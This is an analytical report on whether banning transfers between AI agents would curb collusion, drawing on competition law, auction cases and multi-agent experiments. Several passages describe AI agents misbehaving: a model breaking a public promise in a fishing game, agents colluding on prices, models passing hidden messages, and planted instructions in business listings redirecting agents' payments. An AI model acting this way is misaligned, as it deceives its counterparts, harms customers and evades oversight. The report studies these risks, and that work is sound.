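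A bidder can only retaliate if it knows whom to punish, so in 2008 the FCC hid bidders' identities until the auction was over. By Bajari and Yeo's strictest definition, there were 17 bouts of retaliation in that auction, compared with 38 in 2006. Because bidders placed more than twice as many bids in 2008, the rate fell by about four-fifths, from 2.3 to 0.5 bouts per 1,000 bids. Some companies, including MetroPCS, objected to the anonymity, arguing that small firms needed to know who else was bidding to assure their lenders that a licence was worth its price.

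Blocking a channel works best when the permitted actions are few and standard, because any detail that agents can choose freely may carry a message or a reward. Three spare digits in a bid can encode 1,000 different messages, while a menu of nine amounts can encode only nine. If the menu has one amount, the amount can't carry a message, but a bidder can still signal through its choice of licences. Auctions suit this approach because a bidder needs to state little more than an item and a price. A purchasing agent negotiating a supply contract also has to settle quantities, delivery dates, quality and penalties, usually in free text. Researchers have shown that language models can pass hidden messages to one another.

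Taking decisions away from agents can also take away what they have to trade. In six of Zhang and Shang's worlds, the elected agent assigned the puzzles, and agents promised puzzles ten times and traded votes for puzzles three times. In six others, agents also campaigned and voted, but a program assigned the puzzles at random. Agents in those worlds made no such promises or trades, since the winner had no puzzles to give.

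Random assignment also made the worlds more equal. Zhang and Shang measured inequality by averaging the Gini coefficients for tasks received and energy held. A Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything. The average was 0.085 higher when the elected agent assigned the work (p = 0.025, exactly at their preregistered threshold). Most of the difference came from energy, whose coefficient was 0.149 higher, compared with 0.020 for tasks.

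But on average, the elected agents left puzzles unassigned on 2.7 fewer days per world than the random program did, and the longest stretch any agent went without a task was 1.5 days shorter. A marketplace that assigned jobs by lottery would prevent agents from trading access to them, but it might also leave more jobs unassigned.

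## How does competition law treat payments and information passed between rivals?

Competition law forbids rivals to agree not to compete, but it has no general rule against them paying each other or sharing information. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act contains a similar ban on agreements in the US. A payment or message can be part of an illegal agreement or evidence of one, but a regulator who sees one bidder pay another still has to show what the payment was for.

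The law works this way because rivals also cooperate in ways that help customers. In its 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors, the European Commission gives the example of four laundries, each with 3 per cent of a city's market, that want to serve hotels and hospitals. None could do so alone or with fewer partners, so they share the cost of vans and a call centre and charge a common price. The Commission sees no competition problem. In another example, two bicycle-tyre makers sell everything through a joint company that sets prices and decides which factory fills each order. The Commission considers this unlawful, although the two together have only 14 per cent of the market, because the joint company does little else. Competitors share money and information in both cases, so a ban on transfers would stop the laundries as well as the tyre makers.

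### Information that rivals may not share

Competition law comes closest to a transfer ban in its rules on information exchange between rivals. Under the guidelines, each company must decide for itself how to act in the market. It may watch its rivals and adapt to them, but it may not distort competition through contact that reveals its plans. Such contact can include a one-way disclosure, a press release, or data sent through a supplier, trade association or algorithm.

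Companies can break this rule without promising each other anything. Exchanging sensitive information while preparing an illegal agreement is enough to prove a concerted practice. Authorities presume that companies in a concerted practice use what they learn, unless the companies prove otherwise. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a company that receives such information has to distance itself publicly to avoid liability. If an agent received a rival's price plans and simply carried on, its principal might therefore be liable.

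Whether a message is illegal depends largely on its content. Bird & Bird's *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements* explains that the guidelines do not automatically exempt data above a certain age or infrequent exchanges. Information about future prices or quantities is the most likely to lead to collusion. HSF Kramer's *Overview of the EU Commission's guidance on information exchange* (2023) adds that the level of detail matters, and that an exchange can also harm competitors who are excluded from it.

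The Commission accepts that many information exchanges are useful because they can help companies keep smaller stocks, deliver perishable goods faster and train algorithms on broader data. A buyer and a supplier may generally share what they need to improve production or distribution, so the furniture retailer's agent could ask for a quote. Rivals with a good reason to compare data can reduce the risk by using totals or ranges, exchanging data less often, or hiring a trustee. For example, a trustee could collect data on five factories' energy use and give back only the average.

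### Prices that everyone can see

Public announcements can also help rivals coordinate. Fourteen container shipping companies used to announce price increases of several hundred dollars per container, typically three to five weeks ahead. A company that announced an extra $400 from Shanghai to Rotterdam, for example, could wait to see whether its rivals announced similar increases, and postpone its own if they didn't, without having lost a customer. The announcements gave only the increase, not the full price, so they were of little use to customers.

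According to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2016), the companies ended the practice to settle an investigation that opened in 2013. For three years from December 2016, they had to include at least the five main parts of the price in any price announcement, and could make the announcement no more than 31 days before the price took effect. The announced price was also a binding maximum, so a company could still cut it later but could no longer raise it after seeing what its rivals planned. The Commission never found that the companies had broken the law.

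An older case from Denmark gives stronger evidence that information can raise prices without any payment. Producers of ready-mixed concrete had public list prices but gave customers confidential discounts averaging 25 to 31 per cent. In 1993 the competition authority decided to publish what individual producers actually charged for two grades of concrete, hoping that builders would shop around and push prices down. Instead, average prices rose by 19 per cent between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose by about 2 per cent. Prices at firms in the same area also moved closer together.

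Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard tested other explanations in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997). Construction was recovering, and concrete production rose by almost 20 per cent in 1994 but remained below its 1991 level. In 1987, when output was more than 50 per cent higher than in 1994, producers had used only about 41 per cent of their capacity. Wages and energy prices hardly changed, and the price of cement fell.

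The pattern across regions also fits their explanation that publication helped producers coordinate. Prices rose most around Aarhus, where the published figures covered nearly all the local competitors. They rose less in Copenhagen, where the figures covered only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants were far apart and may have faced little competition even before publication. The main weakness is that the figures begin in January 1994, so nobody can compare the increase with the same firms' earlier prices.

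A lasting secret discount would have shown up in the published figures within about six months. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, profit six months away is worth about 0.98 of profit today. Four sellers can sustain a high price if this figure is at least 0.75, by the earlier formula, so the figures came out soon enough to support one. They helped builders less, because builders could not buy concrete at last quarter's average price. The authority formally ended publication in December 1996. A ban on transfers between producers would have made no difference, since they got the information from the government.

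### Delivery Hero and Glovo

The food delivery company Delivery Hero lawfully bought a minority stake in its competitor Glovo in July 2018. The European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 2 June 2025* (2025) confirms that owning shares in a competitor is not illegal in itself. But in the shareholders' agreement, the companies also agreed not to hire each other's managers, and in October 2018 they extended this to all employees except delivery riders.

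From September 2018, Delivery Hero and Glovo exchanged current prices, pricing plans, costs, capacity and strategy. In January 2020 they began to divide up Europe by staying out of countries where the other operated, coordinating which of them would enter new ones, and buying and selling businesses to remove the remaining overlaps. This continued until Delivery Hero took control of Glovo in July 2022. The European Commission fined them a total of €329 million ($376 million), according to Fortune's *EU fines Delivery Hero and Glovo $376 million* (2025).

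A strict transfer ban would have blocked the original investment and the exchange of plans, but the two companies could still have stayed out of each other's countries, because that required no transfer once both knew what to do.

### RealPage and the landlords

In the RealPage case, competitors' data passed through a shared supplier, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US government and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property management companies as defendants in January 2025. They alleged that the software used landlords' private data on applications, leases, renewals and occupancy to recommend rents to competing landlords. They also alleged that landlords discussed pricing at RealPage's user meetings, but the software could let them benefit from each other's data even if they never spoke.

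The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that the settlement RealPage accepted treats the same data differently depending on its age and use.

| Use of competing landlords' private data | Rule for RealPage |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | Forbidden, with two narrow exceptions |
| Training the software's models | Allowed if the data is at least 12 months old and not from an active lease |
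| Adjusting models by location | Existing models no more finely than by state; future models that use such data, only nationally |
| Collecting it through calls or emails to landlords | Forbidden if used to recommend rents |
| Discussing trends or pricing strategy with landlords | Forbidden if based on such data |

One exception allows some survey data from before 30 September 2024. The other applies when an owner has less than two years of records for a building and no comparable building of their own. RealPage may then use another owner's data, but only from a different local area. RealPage must also let landlords reject its recommendations, and a monitor will check its compliance for three years, which may be extended by 18 months.

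A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, according to Dixon (2026) in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) calls the approval final in its headline but preliminary in its summary. In a separate class action, a court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters, according to Strupp (2026) in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing, and neither court ruled on whether the software broke the law.

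A ban that covered only direct transfers between landlords' agents would miss an arrangement like this, because each agent would send its data to the supplier. It would also miss a single agent that works for several competitors. Willow Bridge, one of the property managers in the case, manages buildings for different owners. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) would bar the company's own software from combining those owners' private data to recommend rents.

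The Willow Bridge terms also show how a rule can restrict the use of information instead of its transfer. Employees may share a building's private data with a genuine buyer, provided nobody uses it to set rents. They may also pass it to a new manager who is taking over the building. Such a rule preserves useful transfers, but someone has to check what the recipient does with the data.

### Money that rivals may pay

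The EU guidelines are less strict about payments. In one example, small shops sell fruit baskets through a joint website at a uniform price. Each shop keeps 90 per cent of the price and pays the rest towards advertising and running costs. The Commission accepts this because the shops could not compete nationally on their own, they still compete with each other outside the website, and other websites offer similar baskets.

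The Commission is also cautious about condemning subcontracts between bidders and does not presume that they are collusive, although bidding rings have used them as rewards. But if two bidders for the same job each plan to hire the other as a subcontractor, this may be a sign of collusion, mainly because such deals usually let them learn each other's bids. Companies may also bid together for a job that none of them could do alone, though they should share only the information the bid requires, and only with staff who need it.

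An authority that investigates a suspicious subcontract therefore has to ask whether the winner needed the help, when the companies agreed on it and what they told each other. Two AI agents could sign thousands of subcontracts in the time it takes to investigate one. This is the best argument for a simpler rule, but such a rule would also catch honest subcontracts.

### Fines and confessions

Authorities punish cartels mainly with fines. In 2016, for example, the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*). Some countries also punish managers. After two Australian waste companies fixed prices, a court banned their former chief executives from managing companies for five years.

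Even a large fine may be too small to deter collusion. An EU fine cannot exceed 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous business year, a limit that reduced Glovo's fine. Suppose a company sells in only one market, and collusion raises its revenue from €100 million to €120 million a year. Its fine could be at most about €12 million, less than the €20 million in extra revenue from a single year. Customers can also sue for damages, but a company that expects to avoid both fines and damages may still find collusion profitable.

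Leniency programmes are meant to get cartel members to betray each other. The first to confess and provide evidence typically escapes the fine or pays much less. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion this way.

Suppose two firms each expect another €30 million from their cartel and each face a 10 per cent chance of a €100 million fine. If both stay silent, each expects to gain €20 million, which is the €30 million minus an expected fine of €10 million. If only one confesses, it earns nothing more from the cartel but pays no fine, and the other pays €100 million. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of being first and expects to lose €50 million.

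Let q be the chance that the other firm confesses. Silence is worth 20(1 − q) − 100q, and confessing is worth −50q. Confessing is better when q is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Leniency can therefore break up a profitable cartel, but only if its members distrust each other enough.

Damages claims weaken this effect, because immunity from a fine does not protect a company from its customers' lawsuits. If exposure also costs each firm €40 million in damages, regardless of who confesses, the threshold in the example rises from 29 to 53 per cent. Greenberg Traurig's *European Commission fines Delivery Hero and Glovo EUR 329 million* reports that leniency applications have fallen in recent years and cites the growth of such lawsuits as one reason. The overall effect of leniency is hard to measure, because nobody can count undiscovered cartels. Fewer applications could mean that fewer cartels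 exist or that fewer confess.

### Statistical screens

A screen is a statistical test for signs of collusion in prices or bids. Suppose three builders usually bid about $100,000, $109,000 and $121,000 for similar jobs. If their bids suddenly become $119,000, $120,000 and $121,000, a screen for unusually close bids would flag them. Other screens flag bidders that seem to take turns winning.

Idowu and colleagues cite several studies in which such methods worked on past cases. García Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) found that machine-learning programs could reliably separate rigged tenders from competitive ones. Huber and colleagues (2022) showed that a program trained on one country's cases can work in others. Wallimann and colleagues (2023) developed screens that still help when only some of the bidders collude.

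These results probably overstate how well screens work, since researchers can test them only on cartels that have already been caught. A screen also gives an authority a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove collusion. The builders' bids, for example, might have converged because their shared steel supplier raised its price.

### What evidence a ban would remove

Most of these tools can work without a record of payments.

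| Tool | Main evidence | Role of payment records |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | Proof of an agreement or concerted practice | Useful but not essential |
| Leniency | A member's documents and testimony | Can confirm the confession |
| Reports from insiders or customers | What the person saw | Can confirm the report |
| Screens | Bids and prices | None |
| Rules on sharing information | Messages, files and software | Little or none |

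The Delivery Hero investigation began with information from national authorities and the Commission's whistleblowing tool, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Inspectors then searched the companies' premises in Berlin and Barcelona. A 2022 ProPublica investigation preceded the government's lawsuit against RealPage.

Payment records matter more when prosecutors have to prove that a suspicious pattern came from an agreement. The cheque that Modern Electric cashed was strong evidence because it had no honest explanation. Payments can also lead to disputes that produce witnesses, as happened after the rigged timber sale. If a ban led rings to use subcontracts and favours instead, investigators would lose some of this evidence.

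A ban on transfers would probably cause only a limited loss of evidence, because only about a third of the US bid-rigging cases that Agranov and Yariv counted mentioned transfers. The loss could be greater with AI agents, because an agent that pays another in stablecoins leaves a public record of the amount and time, which is better evidence than most human cartels leave. A ban might stop some cartels from forming but make the others harder to find.

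A ban would also make some cases easier to prove. If all payments between competing bidders were illegal, an authority would only have to show that a payment had taken place and who controlled the two agents, not what the payment was for.

### Adapting the tools to AI agents

Idowu and colleagues suggest how an online platform could use each of these measures on AI agents. To penalise collusion, it could lower an agent's score, cut off some of its tools or remove it from the market. In one study they describe, Chica and colleagues (2024) simulated pricing programs that learned to collude, then penalised any program whose price was above the market average. Collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. However, this penalty would also hit an honest seller that charged more because its costs were higher.

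Leniency could work even among agents that have never exchanged a message. Banerjee (2023) proposes that a platform protect the income of the first seller to cut a collusive price if the others retaliate by cutting theirs. Each seller would want to be first, and prices would fall. In theory the platform would never have to pay, because the guarantee alone would end the collusion. In practice, a price cut meant to punish a rival looks much like one meant to keep customers. Idowu and colleagues also warn that agents might take turns colluding and reporting each other to collect the rewards.

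Agents built on the same model may be especially hard to turn against each other. In the earlier example, a firm confesses only if it thinks its partner is fairly likely to confess. Two copies of one model might predict each other well enough to know that both will stay silent, but they might just as easily both confess.

Platforms could watch agents more closely than authorities can watch companies, by logging their messages, actions and memory use. They could also make collusion harder from the start with sealed bids, delayed information about rivals, changing pseudonyms and a mix of models. Similarly, the US spectrum auctions hid bidders' identities. But some of these measures conflict. For example, agents that cannot communicate freely may be unable to report a cartel.

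Idowu and colleagues identify three obstacles that apply to most of these tools:

- Attribution is difficult because collusion can emerge from training that nobody designed to produce it. Investigators may be unable to tell which agent, training run or company caused it.
- An agent's identity is easy to change. If a platform bans Model A, its developer can release a slightly altered copy as Model A.1 with a clean record.
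- Collusion can look like cooperation or coincidence. Agents with similar training may choose similar prices without coordinating, and in a new market nobody may know what competitive prices would look like.

Penalties on principals would partly solve the identity problem, because a company could not escape a fine by renaming its agent. They would not help with untethered agents or with companies that exist only to run an agent and can close quickly. A transfer ban would largely avoid the third obstacle, because enforcers would only have to show that a payment happened, but only by treating cooperation and collusion alike.

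### How the law applies to agents in 2026

Addleshaw Goddard sorts collusion by AI agents into four types, based on earlier work on pricing algorithms. Existing law deals well with some of them and poorly with others.

| Type | What happens | Does competition law apply? | Would a ban on transfers between agents stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger | People agree on prices and agents carry out the plan | Yes | Only if the plan needs such transfers |
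| Hub and spoke | Competitors let the same tool make their decisions | Often, but US courts have disagreed | Only if it also covered transfers to the tool's supplier |
| Predictable agent | Each company tells its agent to respond to rivals' prices | Doubtful | No |
| Self-learning | Agents discover for themselves that collusion pays | Doubtful unless they communicate | Only if they need payments or messages |

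In a British case from 2016, two poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used repricing software to do it. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority had no difficulty applying ordinary competition law. In another case that year, a booking system used by Lithuanian travel agents limited the discounts they could offer. The EU's Court of Justice held that the agents could be liable if they knew about the limit and did not publicly distance themselves from it.

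Competition law is much harder to apply to collusion without contact. In 2021 the CMA said it was unclear whether authorities could object when algorithms learned to collude and the companies had no direct contact or "meeting of minds". The pricing agents in the laboratory experiments colluded in this way, and a transfer ban would not cover them because they transferred nothing.

Messages between agents are easier to fit into existing law. In February 2026, an agent on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, urged others to form cartels and received hundreds of replies. The plan was mostly for agents to vote for each other's posts, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes no resulting harm to a market. But the firm thinks that people who run such agents could be responsible if they fail to install safeguards against illegal contact with competitors. This would be a new application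 of the law, though consistent with earlier cases. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) gives a more commercial example, in which purchasing agents for several companies agree on the most they will pay suppliers. The companies could face an antitrust investigation and a dispute with their AI vendor over who should have prevented the agreement.

In early 2026, the French competition authority was still consulting on conversational agents, and a forum of UK regulators was still gathering views on the challenges of agentic AI. California and New York have already passed narrower laws that restrict pricing algorithms in sensitive sectors such as rental housing, according to Addleshaw Goddard.

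## What legitimate cooperation would a ban stop?

A general ban on transfers would stop AI agents from buying from each other, compensating each other and delegating work. Agents that meet only once would lose the most, because neither can count on the other to return a favour later. Bidding rings also benefit most from payments in one-off dealings, so a ban aimed at them would do the most harm to honest agents that don't expect to meet again. In a few relationships, such as that between two bidders in the same auction, honest agents have little reason to pay each other, so a ban would stop almost no legitimate cooperation.

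### Paying for help

Tomašev and colleagues imagine a robot that asks another robot to do a task nearby and pays for its time and energy. Before it accepts, the second robot can pay a third agent, which knows where the other robots are, to help it judge whether the price is fair.

Suppose the task would cost the first robot's owner $10, mostly in travel, and would cost the second robot's owner $3. A payment of $6 leaves the first owner $4 better off and the second $3 better off. Without the payment, the second owner would lose $3 by helping, so the first robot makes the trip, which wastes $7. If one company owns both robots, it can order the second to do the task. A ban on transferring money would then do little harm, but a ban on sharing information would stop the first robot from asking the second for help.

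An agent may also need compensation for giving something up. Suppose agents for two delivery companies want the same loading bay at nine o'clock. Waiting an hour would spoil $500 of fish in one company's van and cost the other $40 in wages. If the fish company pays the other $100 to wait, it saves $400 and the other gains $60. As with the fixed-price holiday room, nobody outside the deal loses. Other transfers are more like rescues than trades, such as the gifts of energy that kept agents running in Zhang and Shang's simulated worlds.

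### A promise that makes cooperation pay

Payments can also change each side's incentives. Suppose two companies' agents start with $1 each, and each can spend its dollar correcting data that, once corrected, is worth $2 to the other company. If both agents do this, each ends up with $2, and if neither does, each keeps $1. If only one does, it ends up with nothing and the other has $3. In this prisoner's dilemma, each agent is better off keeping its dollar whatever the other does, so both end up with $1 instead of $2.

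Now let each agent make a binding promise to pay the other $1.50 if the other corrects its data.

| Who corrects the data | Results without promises (first agent, second agent) | Results with promises (first agent, second agent) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | $2, $2 | $2, $2 |
| Only the first | $0, $3 | $1.50, $1.50 |
| Only the second | $3, $0 | $1.50, $1.50 |
| Neither | $1, $1 | $1, $1 |

With the promises, an agent that corrects its data gets $2 instead of $1.50 if the other does the same, and $1.50 instead of $1 if the other doesn't. Correcting the data is therefore better in both cases, and any promise above $1 has this effect. Both agents then correct their data, so the two payments cancel out, but a ban on payments would still block the deal.

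The two agents need to set the terms together. If the second has already promised $1.50, the first can promise only $1.01. That is still enough to make the second correct its data, but it leaves the first with $2.49 and the second with $1.51. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Jackson and Wilkie (2005) that payments each side commits to alone will not secure cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Some later designs therefore require both parties to accept a contract before it takes effect.

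Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models in this game, with the same payoffs, and in three similar games. They told each model to maximise its own points, then measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved on average.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | |
| New partners, with a record of each partner's past choices | 32% | Information about past behaviour |
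| The same, with records of past partners' own histories | 23% | More such information |
| Same partner repeatedly | 59% | Future dealings |
| Mediator that acts for those who delegate to it | 70% | A third party that both trust |
| Contract with conditional payments | 80% | Money and enforcement |

Agents can still cooperate in other ways if a ban rules out payments. For example, a mediator can announce that it will cooperate on its clients' behalf only if everyone delegates to it. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever models earned most, repeated dealings, mediators and contracts all achieved at least 99 per cent of the gain from cooperation. But strangers with no mediator would have to rely on records of past behaviour, which worked much less well than contracts. A strict ban on sharing information could remove those records too, unless the marketplace supplied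 them.

### How much agents have to share

Researchers let learning programs transfer rewards to each other before language-model agents became common. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) reviews work in which some programs could give part of their reward to others as a gift. Yang and colleagues optimised the gifts to change what the recipients learned in ways that benefited the giver. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) cites related work from 2021 in which small, well-placed rewards could shift a system towards cooperation. Hughes and colleagues let programs use contracts to agree on joint actions, and Christoffersen and colleagues added payments to contracts.

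These contracts can be cumbersome because they have to specify what happens for every combination of actions in every situation. Willis and colleagues propose a single agreement, made in advance, in which each agent keeps a fixed share of its earnings and passes on the rest. They calculate the largest share that agents can keep while still having reason to cooperate.

In the data example, call this share s. An agent that doesn't correct its data saves $1 and keeps s of it. An agent that does correct its data earns $2 for the other agent and gets back $2(1 − s). These amounts are equal when s is 2/3, so each agent has to pass on just over a third of its earnings. Willis and colleagues use a version in which cooperation is worth $3 to the other agent, so each can keep up to three-quarters.

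Honest cooperation may require large transfers of money in one group of agents and small ones in another, depending on who benefits from each agent's help. If an agent's help is worth $3 in total, spread evenly over the others in a group of n, the largest share of its earnings each agent can keep is 3/(n + 2). That is 60 per cent for three agents, but only 25 per cent for ten. If each agent instead helps just one neighbour and receives a share of that neighbour's earnings in return, every agent can keep 75 per cent, however large the group is.

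The same agreement would also help two sellers fix prices. If they split everything they earn equally, neither gains by undercutting the other. Willis and colleagues count only the rewards of the parties to the agreement, so a calculation like theirs would treat the high price as successful cooperation and leave out the customers who pay it. A supervisor couldn't decide whether to allow an agreement from its terms alone and would also have to know whom it harms.

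### Deposits that back up a promise

Agents that can talk but can't pay each other may have little reason to keep their promises. In one game in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), three agents shared a lake from which they could safely take nine fish. Claude Sonnet 4.5 publicly announced that it would catch none, then caught five, reasoning that the others had caught none and the lake would survive.

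A bond gives an agent a reason to keep its promise, because the agent deposits money and loses it if it breaks its word. In the data example, suppose each agent deposits $1.50 with a bank and forfeits it if it doesn't correct its data. Each agent is then better off keeping its promise, whatever the other does. If the other agent cooperates, keeping the promise earns $2 and breaking it earns $1.50, which is $3 minus the deposit. If the other agent doesn't cooperate, keeping the promise earns nothing and breaking it loses 50 cents.

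The agents never pay each other in this arrangement, so a ban limited to transfers between agents might not affect it. The ban would apply if the bank passed a forfeited deposit to the injured party, which many people would consider fair. Someone also has to judge whether the data is correct, which is harder than checking whether a payment arrived.

### Agreeing how much to take

Messages can prevent waste even when no money is involved. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation called GovSim in which five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Whatever is left at the end of a month doubles, up to that limit, so together the agents can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and then talk. Two other versions replace the fish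 with pasture or clean water.

The best of 15 models, GPT-4o, preserved the resource for all 12 months in 53 per cent of runs. When Piatti and colleagues removed the agents' conversations for the four models that had preserved the resource in more than a tenth of their runs, overuse rose by 22 per cent. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on limits at or below what the resource could sustain.

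These models are now old. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated parts of the experiment and added newer models such as DeepSeek-V3. It confirmed that large models could sustain the lake, and found that strong models could lead weaker ones in the same group to behave similarly. It did not repeat the test without conversations.

More recent work suggests that better reasoning can partly replace talk. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim without messages on Qwen3.5, a newer open model. Ordinary agents kept the resource going for an average of about three of the 12 months (27 per cent). Other agents were told to work out from the shared situation whether the group needed to divide the resource, and then to take their own part. They kept it going for about ten months (85 per cent). All five agents ran the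 same model, which made it easier for them to reach the same plan. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that agents with different reasoning styles can reach different plans, so agents from five companies might still need to talk. The experiment also didn't include groups that could talk, so it can't show how much messages would have added.

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents chose at the same time how much to take from a common fund. GPT-5, o3 and three other models preserved the fund in all five runs, but agents gave up little by holding back in this game. Taking $3 from the fund earned an agent one point, while leaving it there earned every agent three-quarters of a point and helped the fund grow.

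Cooperation also depends on who can read the agents' messages. In group games described in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents cooperated 59 per cent of the time without communication, 70 per cent with only private messages and 92 per cent with public ones. Gemini agents cooperated less with private messages (32 per cent) than with no communication (56 per cent). The paper attributes this to side deals and promises that nobody could enforce. Requiring agents to communicate publicly could therefore preserve most of the benefit of communication.

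Useful messages can also be very short. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a pilot study of a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best if all join a risky common project, but an agent that joins alone loses out. Groups of four different models never cooperated when they could not communicate, but cooperation rose to 97 per cent when each agent could send one word. A limit on message length would therefore do little harm to simple coordination, but it would also do little to stop rivals from signalling to each other.

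### Agents that trade for people

A literal ban on all four resources would end markets in which agents act for both buyers and sellers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market of this kind built at Microsoft. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent looked for a restaurant or contractor that met requirements such as particular dishes and outdoor seating. It could search, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. All of these steps except searching involve a transfer.

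The conversations appear to have been worthwhile. Even with an imperfect search tool, agents based on leading commercial models served customers better than a program that chose the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes but had no information about other requirements. When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

However, the agents often chose badly. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones. Customers' total benefit also fell when the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. But the results suggest that the value of such trade depends on how the market is designed, as well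 as on whether agents are allowed to trade.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents traded real goods for people. In December 2025, the company gave 69 employees $100 each and had its model Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then negotiated for them without further instructions. They made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods in person. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned, but 46 per cent of those asked said they would pay for such a service.

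Anthropic also ran unofficial versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model as their agent. The stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. People rated both models' deals as equally fair, so those with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

The employees' agents agreed on prices but did not handle the money. Anthropic added up what each person had bought and sold, and settled the balance with a gift card. A market like this could continue under a ban on payments between agents if people or a central account settled the bills, but a ban on agents exchanging information would stop it.

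There are few good figures for the total amount of trade between agents. Coinbase counted more than 160 million payments by agents in a month, but many of the recipients may be ordinary businesses. Project Deal's $4,000 is tiny, but it is well documented and comes from a market in which agents represented both sides.

### Warnings and limited credentials

Warning other agents about fraud takes almost no effort. Suppose a fraudulent seller can take $200 from each of 100 purchasing agents. If the first victim warns the other 99, the total loss falls from $20,000 to $200. If the ban covered sharing information, each agent would have to discover the fraud for itself, unless the marketplace collected and published complaints.

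But warnings can be false. In some of Bansal and colleagues' tests, a business's description claimed that its competitors had food poisoning cases or were under FBI investigation. Such tricks almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o and two smaller models were much more vulnerable, and hidden instructions often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business. A marketplace that checked warnings before passing them on would prevent some of this, but the warnings would arrive later.

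The risk of manipulation is also a reason to let agents pass on limited credentials. Suppose a trip-planning agent gives a subagent, a helper that does part of the job, a payment token valid for one hotel booking of up to $400. If a website tricks the subagent, the user can lose at most $400. If a ban stops the planning agent from passing on any credentials, it has to make the booking itself, perhaps with a card that has a $10,000 limit, which exposes the user to a larger loss. The user could issue the smaller token directly, but would have to do so for each part of each job.

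Payment companies are already building tools that give agents limited permissions. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which Bansal and colleagues mention, uses cryptographically signed "mandates" for agents' purchases. More than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, helped develop it.

### Where a ban would cost little

Supporters of a ban can reasonably reply that most of these examples involve partners, and that a rule could exempt partners. Two bidders in the same auction rarely need to compensate each other, because the auction determines who gets the item. They can buy data and services from other firms until the auction ends. If they have a good reason to bid together, they can ask the seller for permission. A ban on payments between them, from registration until the seller awards the contract, would do little more than inconvenience honest bidders.

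An agent and the agent that audits it have even less legitimate reason to pay each other. Suppose a contractor's agent submits a false invoice for $1,000 and the client's agent checks it. The contractor would profit from any bribe below $1,000 that got the invoice approved. The auditing agent may need payment for its work, but the client can pay it a fee that doesn't depend on the verdict. The auditing agent also needs information and often read-only access to records. A ban that restricted those could backfire, as happened when a channel too narrow for complete logs led agents to accept unchecked work.

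However, an agent may not know which payments a narrow ban forbids. An agent that buys timber price data every day may not know that the data firm's parent company is bidding for the same contract as its own principal. The auctioneer could publish a list of bidders, but hiding their identities is one of the better defences against retaliation. To enforce the ban and keep bidders anonymous, a marketplace would have to block the forbidden payments itself, and a blocked payment would still reveal to the agent that it had found a rival.

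| Resource | Honest cooperation that a ban would stop | Settings where the loss is small |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Purchases, compensation, conditional payments, and forfeited deposits that go to the injured party | Bidders in the same auction; an agent and its auditor; agents of one principal, which can order them to help |
| Compute | Lending spare capacity; keeping a partner's agent running during a joint job | Rivals that can each rent their own; an agent and its auditor |
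| Credentials | Delegating part of a job with limited access | Agents of competing principals; auditors, if they keep read-only access |
| Information | Price requests, instructions, warnings, and agreements on how to share a resource | Private messages between rivals about future bids or prices |

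## Would a ban keep agents from accumulating money, compute or power?

A ban on transfers would do little to stop an agent from accumulating resources, because an agent can gain a great deal by earning money from people, investing its profits or taking things without permission. The ban would directly stop only pooling, in which several agents combine what they have. Laws on what an AI system may own cover more of these routes, but some scholars argue that such laws would make the most capable systems more dangerous.

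### Seven ways to accumulate

| Route | Example | Effect of a ban on transfers between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Earning | An agent sells translations | Stops sales to other agents, but not to people or firms |
| Investing | It spends its profits on shares or extra computing power | None, if the seller is a person or firm |
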